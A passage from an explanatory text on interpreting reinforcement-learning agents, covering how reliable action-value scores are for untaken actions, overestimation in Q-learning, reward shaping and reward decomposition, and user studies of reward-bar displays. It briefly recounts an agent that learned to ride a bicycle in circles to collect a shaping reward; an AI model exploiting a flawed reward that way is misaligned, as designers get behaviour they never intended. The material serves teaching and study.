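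All of these measures rely on the agent's own scores, so they can miss the decisions it scores least accurately. An agent that doesn't recognise a threat may give the blocking square much the same score as the others, and the decision will then look unimportant. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Huang and colleagues instead ask a person who knows the task to look for gaps in the agent's list of critical states, such as a car's list that leaves out red lights. Such gaps are hard to spot. In their test with 72 people and the video game Pong, people rated an agent much lower for trust after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state, but a missing critical state had no significant effect on their ratings.

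## Can the scores of untaken actions be trusted?

An agent that learns from its own experience mostly discovers the outcomes of the actions it prefers, because it rarely takes the others. A display of all actions therefore shows well-tested scores next to barely tested ones and draws them all the same way.

### Errors that experience corrects and errors that last

Suppose an agent scores left at +5 and right at +3, but left is really worth +4 and right +6. The agent goes left, gets less than it expected and lowers left's score to about +4. This is still above +3, so it keeps going left, and only an exploratory move to the right would reveal the larger error in right's score. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) explain in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that an agent that overrates an unfamiliar action will try it, collect data and correct the score. This process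 doesn't reliably correct the score of an underrated action, because the low score makes the agent less likely to try it.

An ordinary training step in a neural network compares only the taken action's score with a target, but it adjusts layers that all the actions share, so the other scores change too. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, make this sharing deliberate by adding a common baseline to all the scores at a state. In the simplest version of their method, with a table of values and four actions, a step that raises the taken action's score by 7 points raises each of the others by 6. The sharing speeds up learning because actions at the same state often have similar values. But a viewer would see three scores rise although the agent had learned nothing specific about those actions.

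Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a network learns about actions it doesn't choose. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games, with the same design but different starting weights. One agent in each pair, the active one, chose all the moves, and both learned from the resulting experience in the same order. The two networks usually gave similar scores to the action the active agent preferred, but their scores for the other actions were less similar. After 100 million steps, their top choices differed in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

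Some of these disagreements may have been near ties, since many moves in Atari games make little difference. But the passive agent generally played much worse than the active one, so near ties can't explain all of them. The passive agent did better when the active agent explored more. It also improved when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and when half did, it matched the active agent.

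In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and kept training a copy of it to predict the frozen agent's rewards. The copy predicted them well overall but made large errors on actions that the frozen agent rarely took. A designer who checked only the chosen actions would have missed these errors.

Some errors in the scores don't affect comparisons between actions. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) splits the error in an action value into a part shared by all actions at a state and a part specific to one action. If every score is 2 points too high, the margins between them are still correct. *Common-Mode Errors Limit Low-Timestep Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2026) finds that the shared part dominates in one type of network, the deep spiking Q-network.

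A small error in one action's score can change the ranking if the margins between scores are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an agent for the game Seaquest whose action values averaged 15, while the margin between its best and second-best actions averaged 0.04. A 1% error in a score of 15 would be 0.15, nearly four times that margin.

### Why the top score is often too high

Q-learning, the method that Mnih and colleagues used for Atari, has a built-in tendency to overestimate. After each step, the agent moves the score of the action it took towards this target:

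$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next state, and the last term is the agent's highest score for any action in that state. So only part of the feedback comes from the environment, and the rest is the agent's own estimate.

Suppose the next state has four actions, each worth exactly 10, and the network scores them at 9.2, 9.7, 10.5 and 10.6. The errors average to zero, but the training target uses the highest score. With no reward on this step and no discounting, the action that led here gets a target of 10.6 instead of 10. Its inflated score then enters the targets of earlier actions. A display of the four scores would also show a best and a worst action, even though all four are equally good.

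van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate the average size of this error for a simple case. If m actions are equally good and each score has an independent error anywhere between −1 and +1, the highest score is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This comes to 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for 18, the largest number in Atari. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz had described the effect in 1993, but nobody knew how much it mattered in practice.

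Van Hasselt and colleagues let trained agents play and compared the predicted values with the discounted rewards the agents received. In all six games for which they plotted the results, the predictions ended up much too high. In two of them the overestimation was extreme, and the agent's game score fell when it began. Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the best next action with the current network but takes its value from an older copy, which is less likely to have made the same error.

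Double DQN reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that it still overestimated scores in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of scores, and using each to evaluate actions chosen using the other, reduced overestimation in 42 games. When the two sets had entirely separate networks, the scores were often too low instead, and the agents played slightly worse than those with partly shared networks. Good play is therefore weak evidence that an agent's scores are accurate.

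Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) found that the original method, without the remedy, overestimated scores in all 57 games, and that their shared baseline reduced the error in every game. The studies measured these errors on actions the agents took during evaluation, so they don't directly measure how accurate the rejected actions' scores are.

### Agents that learn from a fixed set of records

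In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of human driving, and can't try actions to collect more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent's action values as answers to a counterfactual question about what would happen if the agent took a particular action in a particular situation. For many actions, the records don't include that outcome.

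In a table of values, an action that never appears in the records keeps its random starting score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this score can still be the highest in its state and so enter the targets used to update other actions' scores. A neural network instead estimates the score by generalising from similar cases, and its estimate may be better than a random number or much worse.

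Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the danger by training an agent to control a simulated hopping robot, using a million steps recorded from an expert. The records contained the expert's good choices but little evidence of what would happen after bad ones. The new agent soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. The robot's actions are continuous, so no display could list them all, but an agent that chooses from a short list can also lack evidence about the actions not taken.

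Many offline methods now lower the scores of unfamiliar actions on purpose. *SMAC* (2026) calls this approach pessimism and lists it among the main remedies, along with keeping the agent close to the actions in its records. A simple version subtracts a penalty that is large where the records are thin. These invented scores show how this can affect a display:

| Action | Estimate | Penalty for thin records | Score shown |
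|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Rarely recorded | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The penalty makes it safer to act on the scores but harder to explain them. A viewer who sees only the last column would conclude that the agent's estimate is lower for the rarely recorded action, when it is actually higher but based on little evidence. Separate columns for the estimate and the penalty would prevent this mistake. Some methods can't provide them because they build the pessimism into training and never produce a separate penalty.

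### What happens after the rejected action

Even an accurate score describes only one possible future. For a rejected action, that future depends on how the agent learned its scores.

| Source of the scores | What follows the rejected action |
|---|---|
| Random playouts | Both sides move at random to the end |
| Values of the agent's own policy | The agent returns to its usual behaviour |
| Q-learning | The agent takes its highest-scored action at every later step |

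A score from Q-learning, or from evaluating the agent's own policy, estimates how well the agent will do if it takes an action once and then returns to its normal choices. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a robot that can hold two boxes but has learned to carry one. Its score for picking up a second box estimates the result of picking it up now and acting as usual afterward, so it doesn't show how well the robot could do if it learned to plan its route around carrying two.

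The 9-4-4 agent belongs in the first row. Dodge and colleagues trained it on the results of ten random games per move, for rejected moves as well as the chosen one. This avoids two of the problems described so far. The agent gets evidence about moves it wouldn't choose, and its training targets don't contain a maximum over the network's own scores, because they come from finished games.

The drawback, as on the small tic-tac-toe board, is that the scores describe random play. Suppose that 20 squares are empty after the agent's move and the opponent can win at once by taking one of them. A competent opponent will take it, so the true value of the agent's move is −1. A random opponent takes that square on its next move only one time in 20, and gets it half the time if play continues until the board is full. The agent may also win in the meantime, so a move that leaves the threat open can score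 close to 0, and the scores understate the value of blocking it. Targets of this kind would help produce the low scores for defensive moves that one of Dodge and colleagues' participants noticed.

The agent also trained against a random opponent and learned to beat it in 98.2% of games. Dodge and colleagues considered its play good enough for sensible explanations but "nowhere near optimal".

### How noisy is a target from ten games?

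Let w be the true chance of winning after a move under random play, and l the chance of losing. A single game counts as +1, 0 or −1, so the standard error of the average over ten games is:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{10}}$$

If wins and losses are equally likely and there are no draws, the standard error of a target averaged over ten playouts is √(1/10), or about 0.32. A move with a true score of 0 would often get a target of +0.2 or −0.4. The standard error of the difference between two such moves is about 0.45. Koujalgi and colleagues report several close decisions, including one with a margin of 0.0109. To measure a difference with a standard error of 0.01 from playouts alone, a designer would need about 20,000 games for each move.

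The network's scores can be much less noisy than its individual targets. Dodge and colleagues trained it over 125,000 games, so its training included many similar positions, each with its own random errors. If it learned to treat 1,000 of these positions alike, averaging their targets would reduce the noise from 0.32 to about 0.01. But the positions are never exactly alike, and if the network fails to account for a difference that matters, such as a single piece that blocks a row, more random games would not correct the error.

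The choice of training loss adds a smaller error. Dodge and colleagues penalised the network by the absolute difference between its prediction and the target, which favours the median target, whereas a squared penalty would favour the mean. If a random opponent wins 5% of games after some move, about 60% of ten-game sets will contain no losses. The median share of losses is then 0, so training pushes the prediction towards 0 instead of 5%.

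Every playout of an immediately winning move ends at once with the same result, so sampling noise in the target can't explain why F3, the winning move in Dodge's log, scored only +0.24.

### When scores from different decisions can't be compared

An agent may learn slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, but these can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

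Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher near the goal. On every step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives this extra reward:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent that moves to a better state gains a bonus, and it loses the bonus if it goes back. To see what this does to the action values, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

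$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\dots$$

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the path. If the path ends in a state with a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing as long as the potentials are bounded.) Every path from s₀ therefore gains the same extra total, whatever the agent does, and so does the average over paths:

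$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not only the best one. The invented scores below show how this affects a display.

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best scores before shaping | 6 and 5 | 7 and 4 |
| Potential of the state | 2 | 6 |
| Best and second-best scores after shaping | 4 and 3 | 1 and −2 |
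| Margin, before and after | 1 | 3 |

Shaping doesn't change the best action, the margin, or the other measures of importance based on differences between scores, such as the highest minus the average. It doesn't change softmax probabilities either. But the best score rises from 6 to 7 without shaping and falls from 4 to 1 with it. A viewer of a chart like Scores Through-Time would think the agent's prospects had got worse, when the task was going slightly better.

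The extreme case is a potential equal to the value of the best action at each state. Ng and colleagues' result implies that every best action then scores exactly 0. Each margin would still be correct, but the top of the chart would be a flat line whether the agent was about to succeed or fail.

The 9-4-4 scores don't have this problem, because they are always a win share minus a loss share. For other agents, a designer can tell viewers whether the rewards include shaping, or add Φ(s) back before drawing the chart. But the result applies only to exact values. A network trained with shaped rewards may make different errors from one trained without them, so its margins may still change somewhat.

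### Agents that produce probabilities

Some agents never estimate what each action is worth. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in robotics and in training language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the basic rule, in which θ stands for the network's weights and J for the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

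A is the action's advantage over the agent's average choice in that state. Training makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The rule uses the advantages of actions the agent took and doesn't require the network to output the values of other actions.

Training an agent on the action it took also changes the probabilities of the actions it didn't take, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It takes the first, which has an advantage of 1. One training step of size 1 on the softmax scores changes the probabilities to about 68%, 18% and 14%. The second and third actions now look worse, although the agent tried neither.

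Readers also can't work out from the probabilities how much better one action is than another. If one action earns 10.1 points and another earns 10, an agent that keeps improving will come to choose the first nearly every time. It would do the same if the second earned −500. In both cases, a display would show nearly 100% for the first action and nearly 0% for the second.

Many policy-gradient agents also have a value network, but it usually gives one number for the whole state rather than one for each action. A designer could get the missing scores by running the network on the state that each action leads to. In a task with random outcomes, this would require averaging over several possible next states. The network learned from states that the agent visited, so it may be unreliable on states that only rejected actions reach.

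### Moves that a search barely explored

A program that searches ahead can estimate the value of a rejected move by trying it and looking at what follows. But the search is designed to find a good move quickly, so it concentrates on promising ones. A typical program next explores the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that is larger for moves tried less often. Many programs also use a neural network's initial estimates to decide which moves to explore.

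Suppose a search makes 1,000 tries, including 900 of the best move and 4 of a poor one. If each try were an independent game with equal chances of +1 and −1, the standard error of the average score would be about 0.03 for the best move and 0.5 for the poor one. In modern programs, a try often ends with a network's estimate instead of a finished game. The errors of different tries are then correlated, so extra tries may reduce the error of the average by less than they would if the tries were independent.

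Four tries may also miss the opponent's best reply, which makes a bad move look playable. A good sacrifice can look terrible until the search reaches the winning move several turns later. The program needs only enough evidence to prefer another move, not an exact score for the rejected one. If a display shows the averages without the number of tries, a viewer can't tell which averages to trust.

### How a designer can check the scores

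The most direct way to check the scores is to play out the rejected actions. The designer resets a simulator to the decision, forces the agent to take a rejected action, lets the game continue, and repeats this many times. If each game ends in +1 or −1, 400 games per action reduce the standard error of the average result to 0.05 or less. Checking 20 legal squares therefore takes 8,000 games per decision, which is too slow for a live display but practical for a sample of decisions.

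The playouts have to follow the same kind of play that the scores are based on. For the 9-4-4 agent, random games would test whether the network had learned its targets. Games against a strong opponent would test whether those targets are useful for judging a real game, and an agent could fail this test even if it had learned its targets well.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a value network's scores in language models that solve mathematics problems. They took points partway through a solution, had the model complete it 256 times from each, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Estimates from a few fresh completions (nine by default) picked the best step far more reliably.

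The same value network scored well on a standard measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for. Its score was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A network can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good next steps from bad ones on the same problem. An all-action display compares actions within a single state, so a designer should test how well the network ranks those actions as well as its overall accuracy.

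Playouts also require a way to return to the point where the agent made its decision. This is easy with a language model, because the designer can feed the unfinished text back in. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that many standard environments can be restarted only from the beginning. In those environments, a designer might have to add a save function or replay the earlier actions, and replaying works only if nothing in the environment is random.

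An easier check compares the scores with the rewards the agent later collects, as van Hasselt and colleagues did. It shows whether the chosen actions' scores are too high, but it can't test the scores of other actions unless the agent sometimes takes those actions. A designer can occasionally make the agent take a rejected action and record what follows. This is harmless in a board game but could be dangerous when the agent is driving a car or treating a patient.

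Displays can also show how uncertain each score is. One method is to train several networks from different starting weights and draw the range of their scores for each action. A wide range means the training data did not determine the score. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that unfamiliar actions tend to have both greater uncertainty and larger errors, which supports treating a wide range as a warning. A narrow range is less informative, because networks trained on the same flawed targets can all learn the same wrong score. For example, ten versions of the 9-4-4 agent might all underrate the same blocking move.

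For a search program, the designer can display how many times the search tried each action, as Lizzie does. For other agents, the designer can record how often each action appears in training in similar states, although someone has to decide which states count as similar. The display could then fade scores based on little experience, so viewers can tell actions the agent has found to be poor from those it has hardly tried.

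## Can a score be split to show why one action beat another?

The difference between two actions' scores shows how strongly an agent prefers one, but not what it expects to gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing car that swerves. The car's action values show that swerving scored higher than driving straight on, without showing whether the swerve brought the car closer to the goal or kept it from crashing.

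Designers often calculate a reward by adding several amounts, but an ordinary agent receives only the sum. OpenAI's reward for the video game Dota 2, for example, combined more than ten amounts, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. In *reward decomposition*, the agent receives each amount separately and learns a separate action value for each kind of reward. Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the method to explain an agent's choices.

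### One value for each kind of reward

If c stands for a kind of reward, the total reward and the total action value are both sums:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)\qquad\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of kind c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The second sum holds only if every part is computed for the same policy after that action. The agent still takes the action with the highest total.

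The display draws a cluster of bars for every action, with one bar for each kind of reward. Gains rise above the zero line and losses hang below it. To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one cluster from the other:

$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for the first action and a negative one is a reason against it. Together the differences add up to the margin. Here are invented values for a delivery robot that takes a short route through a crowded square instead of a long route around it:

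| Kind of reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time deliveries | 90 | 50 | +40 |
| Energy | −20 | −45 | +25 |
| Wear | −5 | −13 | +8 |
| Complaints | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| Collisions | −55 | −13 | −42 |
| **Total** | **2** | **−23** | **+25** |

A display of total scores would show only the last row. With the split, a viewer can see that the robot accepts a higher risk of collisions to save time and energy.

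The differences between matching bars matter more than their heights. If the robot also earned 200 points for staying in service, whichever route it took, the bar for those points would be the tallest in both clusters but would not affect the choice.

### The smallest set of reasons that justifies a choice

A list of ten or more differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. For the robot, it works like this:

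1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Collisions and complaints come to 48.
2. Add up the advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed that number. On-time deliveries give only 40, but adding energy brings the sum to 65. These two advantages are the positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smaller of those two advantages again, which leaves 40.
4. Add up the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed this new number. Collisions are enough, at 42, so they are the negative half, MSX⁻.

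In symbols, with |M| for the number of reasons in a set M:

$$\text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d,\qquad d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

$$\text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v,\qquad v=\sum_{c\in\text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in\text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

The result uses three of the five differences. The robot's gains in punctuality and energy together outweigh all the short route's disadvantages, and both gains are needed because of the collision risk.

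How much an MSX shortens the list of reasons depends on the decision. Sometimes it needs every reason and shortens nothing. If the chosen action is better in every respect, both halves are empty. An MSX shows only that the agent's own predictions favour the action, so if the robot underestimates collisions, the explanation will contain the same error.

### When the parts don't match the agent's behaviour

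The parts also have to describe the same future, and this depends on how the agent learns them. Each part moves towards the reward just received plus the part's own value at the next step, but the methods differ in which next action they assume:

| Method | Next action assumed by each part |
|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for that kind of reward alone |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes in training, including random exploration |
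| Decomposed Q-learning | The action with the highest total |

Juozapaitis and colleagues show how HRA can go wrong in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its bars showed that this was because taking the treasure would end the episode, while any other move left the agent free to collect gold later. HRA calculated the gold and treasure parts of the score separately, each as if the agent would go for that reward. The agent added the two together and preferred to wait, although it collected neither by doing so.

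The other two methods learned the best policy in this world, and the parts they learned nearly matched the exact values. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that the parts learned by decomposed Q-learning converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

The split also exposed problems in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing depended mainly on shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. If the shaping had the form that Ng and colleagues proved harmless and the learned values were exact, the shaping bar would have the same height for every action and cancel out of every comparison. The bars differed, so either the shaping did not have that form or the learned values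 were inaccurate.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also noticed that the HRA agent predicted large positive values for some penalties, which can only be negative. They traced this to the training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on and then fed them back into its own targets. A total score would have hidden the error, because a total can reasonably be positive.

These case studies by experts are good evidence that the split is useful for debugging. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together. The case studies don't show whether the bars help non-experts.

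### The Four Towers experiment

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They reported the results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and published a fuller analysis in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The participants watched an agent play the tank game Four Towers. The agent gained points when enemies suffered damage and lost points when it or its friends did. It learned a separate value for each of six kinds of reward: damage to enemy forts, damage to friendly forts, damage to towns and cities, and the destruction of each of these three types of target. The screen showed one bar per kind of reward for each of the four actions, or 24 bars in total.

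The researchers compared four groups. One saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Saliency maps mark the parts of the input that most affect the agent's scores. To make them, the researchers altered one property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the score changed.

At each of 14 decisions, participants looked at the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers gave these descriptions a mental model score, with a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

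| Comparison of mental model scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. But the second row suggests that the bars contributed to that higher score. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the bars alone.

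However, people who saw bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. Those with both explanations took longer at every decision than the time added by bars and maps separately would predict, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Part of this burden came from the maps, because the group with both explanations could look at a set of maps for every bar, while the saliency group saw a single row.

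People who were given more information sometimes made worse predictions. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. One person without explanations correctly predicted the attack at decision 6 by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A person with both explanations tried to combine the tank's own health, the friend-or-enemy maps and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

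The bars helped more when the map included an enemy tank. Most people expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of its six reward types was for damaging tanks. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and about two-thirds of them had seen the bars. But at decision 10, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

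The bars also changed how people made their predictions. Many participants who saw them tried to guess what the next bars would look like and worked out the action from that. The group with bars alone mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups, so some of them may have overlooked useful information on the map.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) looked back on the experiment in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* and concluded that each explanation had strengths but none was best overall.

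### Penalties for attacks the agent would never make

The most specific discovery in Four Towers was a flaw in the agent's values. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option, yet its bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies.

Anderson and colleagues traced this to SARSA, the learning rule they had used. SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent follows in training, which includes random exploratory moves. Suppose two of the four objects on every map are friendly, the agent loses 100 points for attacking a friend, and it explores at 10% of its decisions. It would attack a friend by accident 5% of the time, losing an average of 5 points per decision. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Anderson and colleagues used, all later decisions together count nine times as much as the current one, so the predicted score of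 each action would include a penalty of 45 points. After training, the agent stopped exploring and no longer attacked friends by accident, but the predicted penalties remained.

If every action led to an equally long game, the 45 points would appear in every cluster and cancel out. But an attack that gets the tank killed ends the game and avoids the later penalties, so the flaw made survival look worse than it was. The participant with the highest mental model score noticed this, writing that by decision 3 the agent had given a positive value to destroying itself.

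Eight participants pointed out that the agent gave too much weight to harming its friends, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight being in the two groups with bars would have been about 1 in 250. The researchers picked out this pattern after seeing the answers, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence. But there is another reason to believe the result. Only the bars showed the penalty, and a total score would have included it without identifying it. Still, more than 50 other participants saw the bars and didn't mention the problem.

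Exploring less in training would reduce the penalty, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that it would also leave the agent with less evidence about the actions it doesn't prefer. Decomposed Q-learning avoids this trade-off because the agent can explore while learning the values of the policy without exploration.

### Bars combined with summaries of important moments

A cluster of bars explains one decision, so somebody has to choose which decisions to show. Septon and colleagues combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method of selecting important moments by differences in action values. They ran the same four-group experiment with a driving agent (127 participants) and with Pacman (159). The groups saw either important or randomly sampled moments, shown as either short videos or still images with reward bars.

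Participants were given pairs of reward types, such as speeding up and changing lanes, and judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. In both tasks, the groups with bars did significantly better than those without. Selecting important moments helped significantly only in Pacman, and only without bars. Averaged over all agents, bars with important moments were no better than bars with random moments.

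The combination did better for some agents whose priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often participants ranked these two correctly:

| | Random moments | Important moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos without bars | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with bars | 44% | 55% |

The gain from 44% to 55% is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, which moments people saw mattered more than whether they saw bars. About 30% of people who saw important moments identified this preference, with or without bars. Among those who saw random moments, 20% identified it with bars and 12% without them.

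The task suited the bars unusually well, because asking which reward the agent prioritises is close to asking which bar is taller. In Pacman, Septon and colleagues used the agents' Q-values, along with their behaviour, to decide which answers were correct. They acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. They trained their agents with HRA and checked that this didn't reduce the driving agent's rewards, but they didn't check whether the bars matched the rewards the agent would go on to receive.

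A tall bar can also mislead people about an agent's priorities, because its height depends on how many rewards the agent expects as well as how much each one is worth. Pacman earns 1 point for an ordinary pill and 5 for a power pill, but the maze has far more ordinary pills. If the agent expects to eat 30 ordinary pills and one power pill, the bars show 30 and 5.

The Pacman display showed bars only for the chosen action, so its benefit must have come from splitting the score rather than from showing scores for rejected actions.

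### Bars combined with videos of the rejected action

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six projects that combine reward decomposition with another method. One of them, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), adds videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-choice action. The program forces the agent to take that action, then lets it drive normally for seven steps. The video shows this outcome together with the outcome of the agent's first choice.

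In an experiment with 115 participants, people again judged which rewards a driving agent prioritized. They were right 31% of the time with a summary alone, 42% with the videos of alternatives, 45% with the bars and 64% with both. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three explanations and were right 40% of the time with the videos, 48% with the bars and 63% with both. The difference between bars and videos was not significant in either experiment, but people did clearly better with both than with either one.

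However, the combined display added bars for the second-choice action, while the display with bars alone showed only the chosen one. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra bars rather than the videos. In the second experiment, people always saw the combination last, when they had the most practice. Just over half ranked it as their least favourite explanation, and one called it "too confusing."

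These experiments show that reward bars can help people. None of them included a group that saw every action's total score without the split, so they don't show how much better the bars are than total scores alone.

### Splitting by time, and changing the weights

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits an action value by time as well as by kind of reward, so a viewer can see when the agent expects each reward. For the robot, this could separate the risk of a collision in the next minute from the risk of one much later on the route.

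In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a split by time alone. They trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals, and 100 participants tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. With a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, whose goal participants identified half the time because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. With a video of a similar situation from the agent's training, overall accuracy was 53%.

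This result suggests that people struggle to work out a goal from the size and timing of rewards. It isn't evidence against bars that name the rewards, because the participants saw no names. The participants were also often overconfident, so a designer can't rely on users to report that an explanation has failed.

A split also makes it possible to ask what would happen if the rewards had different weights. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) writes the value of a football player's action as

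$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c \theta_c\,\psi_c(s,a)$$

where ψ_c is the expected future amount of some feature of play and θ_c is its weight in the reward. An analyst can change the weights afterwards and see how the ranking of actions changes. In the robot example, doubling the weight on collisions lowers the short route to −53 and the long route to −36, so the long route comes out ahead. But the expected amounts still assume the old behaviour. A robot trained with the heavier penalty might cross the square more slowly and have fewer collisions there.

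### What a split leaves out

Reward decomposition needs a reward that divides into parts people understand. Designers who wrote the reward as a sum can often use its terms as the parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns several named parts. The designer should still check that these add up to the original reward. If the code multiplies two quantities, such as speed and safety, there may be no natural way to divide the result between them.

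When only wins and losses affect the reward, a score has few parts to split. The 9-4-4 agent's score is already a win share minus a loss share, so its display could show two bars for each square. Viewers could then distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, but the screen would have 72 bars.

Even an accurate split shows only which kind of reward made the difference. The robot's collision bar doesn't show whether the danger comes from a child, a cyclist or a wet patch of ground, or where on the route the robot expects it. On the small tic-tac-toe board, a bar for losses would show why top left beats top middle, but it wouldn't point to the two Os in the left-hand column.

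## Do people who see the scores predict the agent better?

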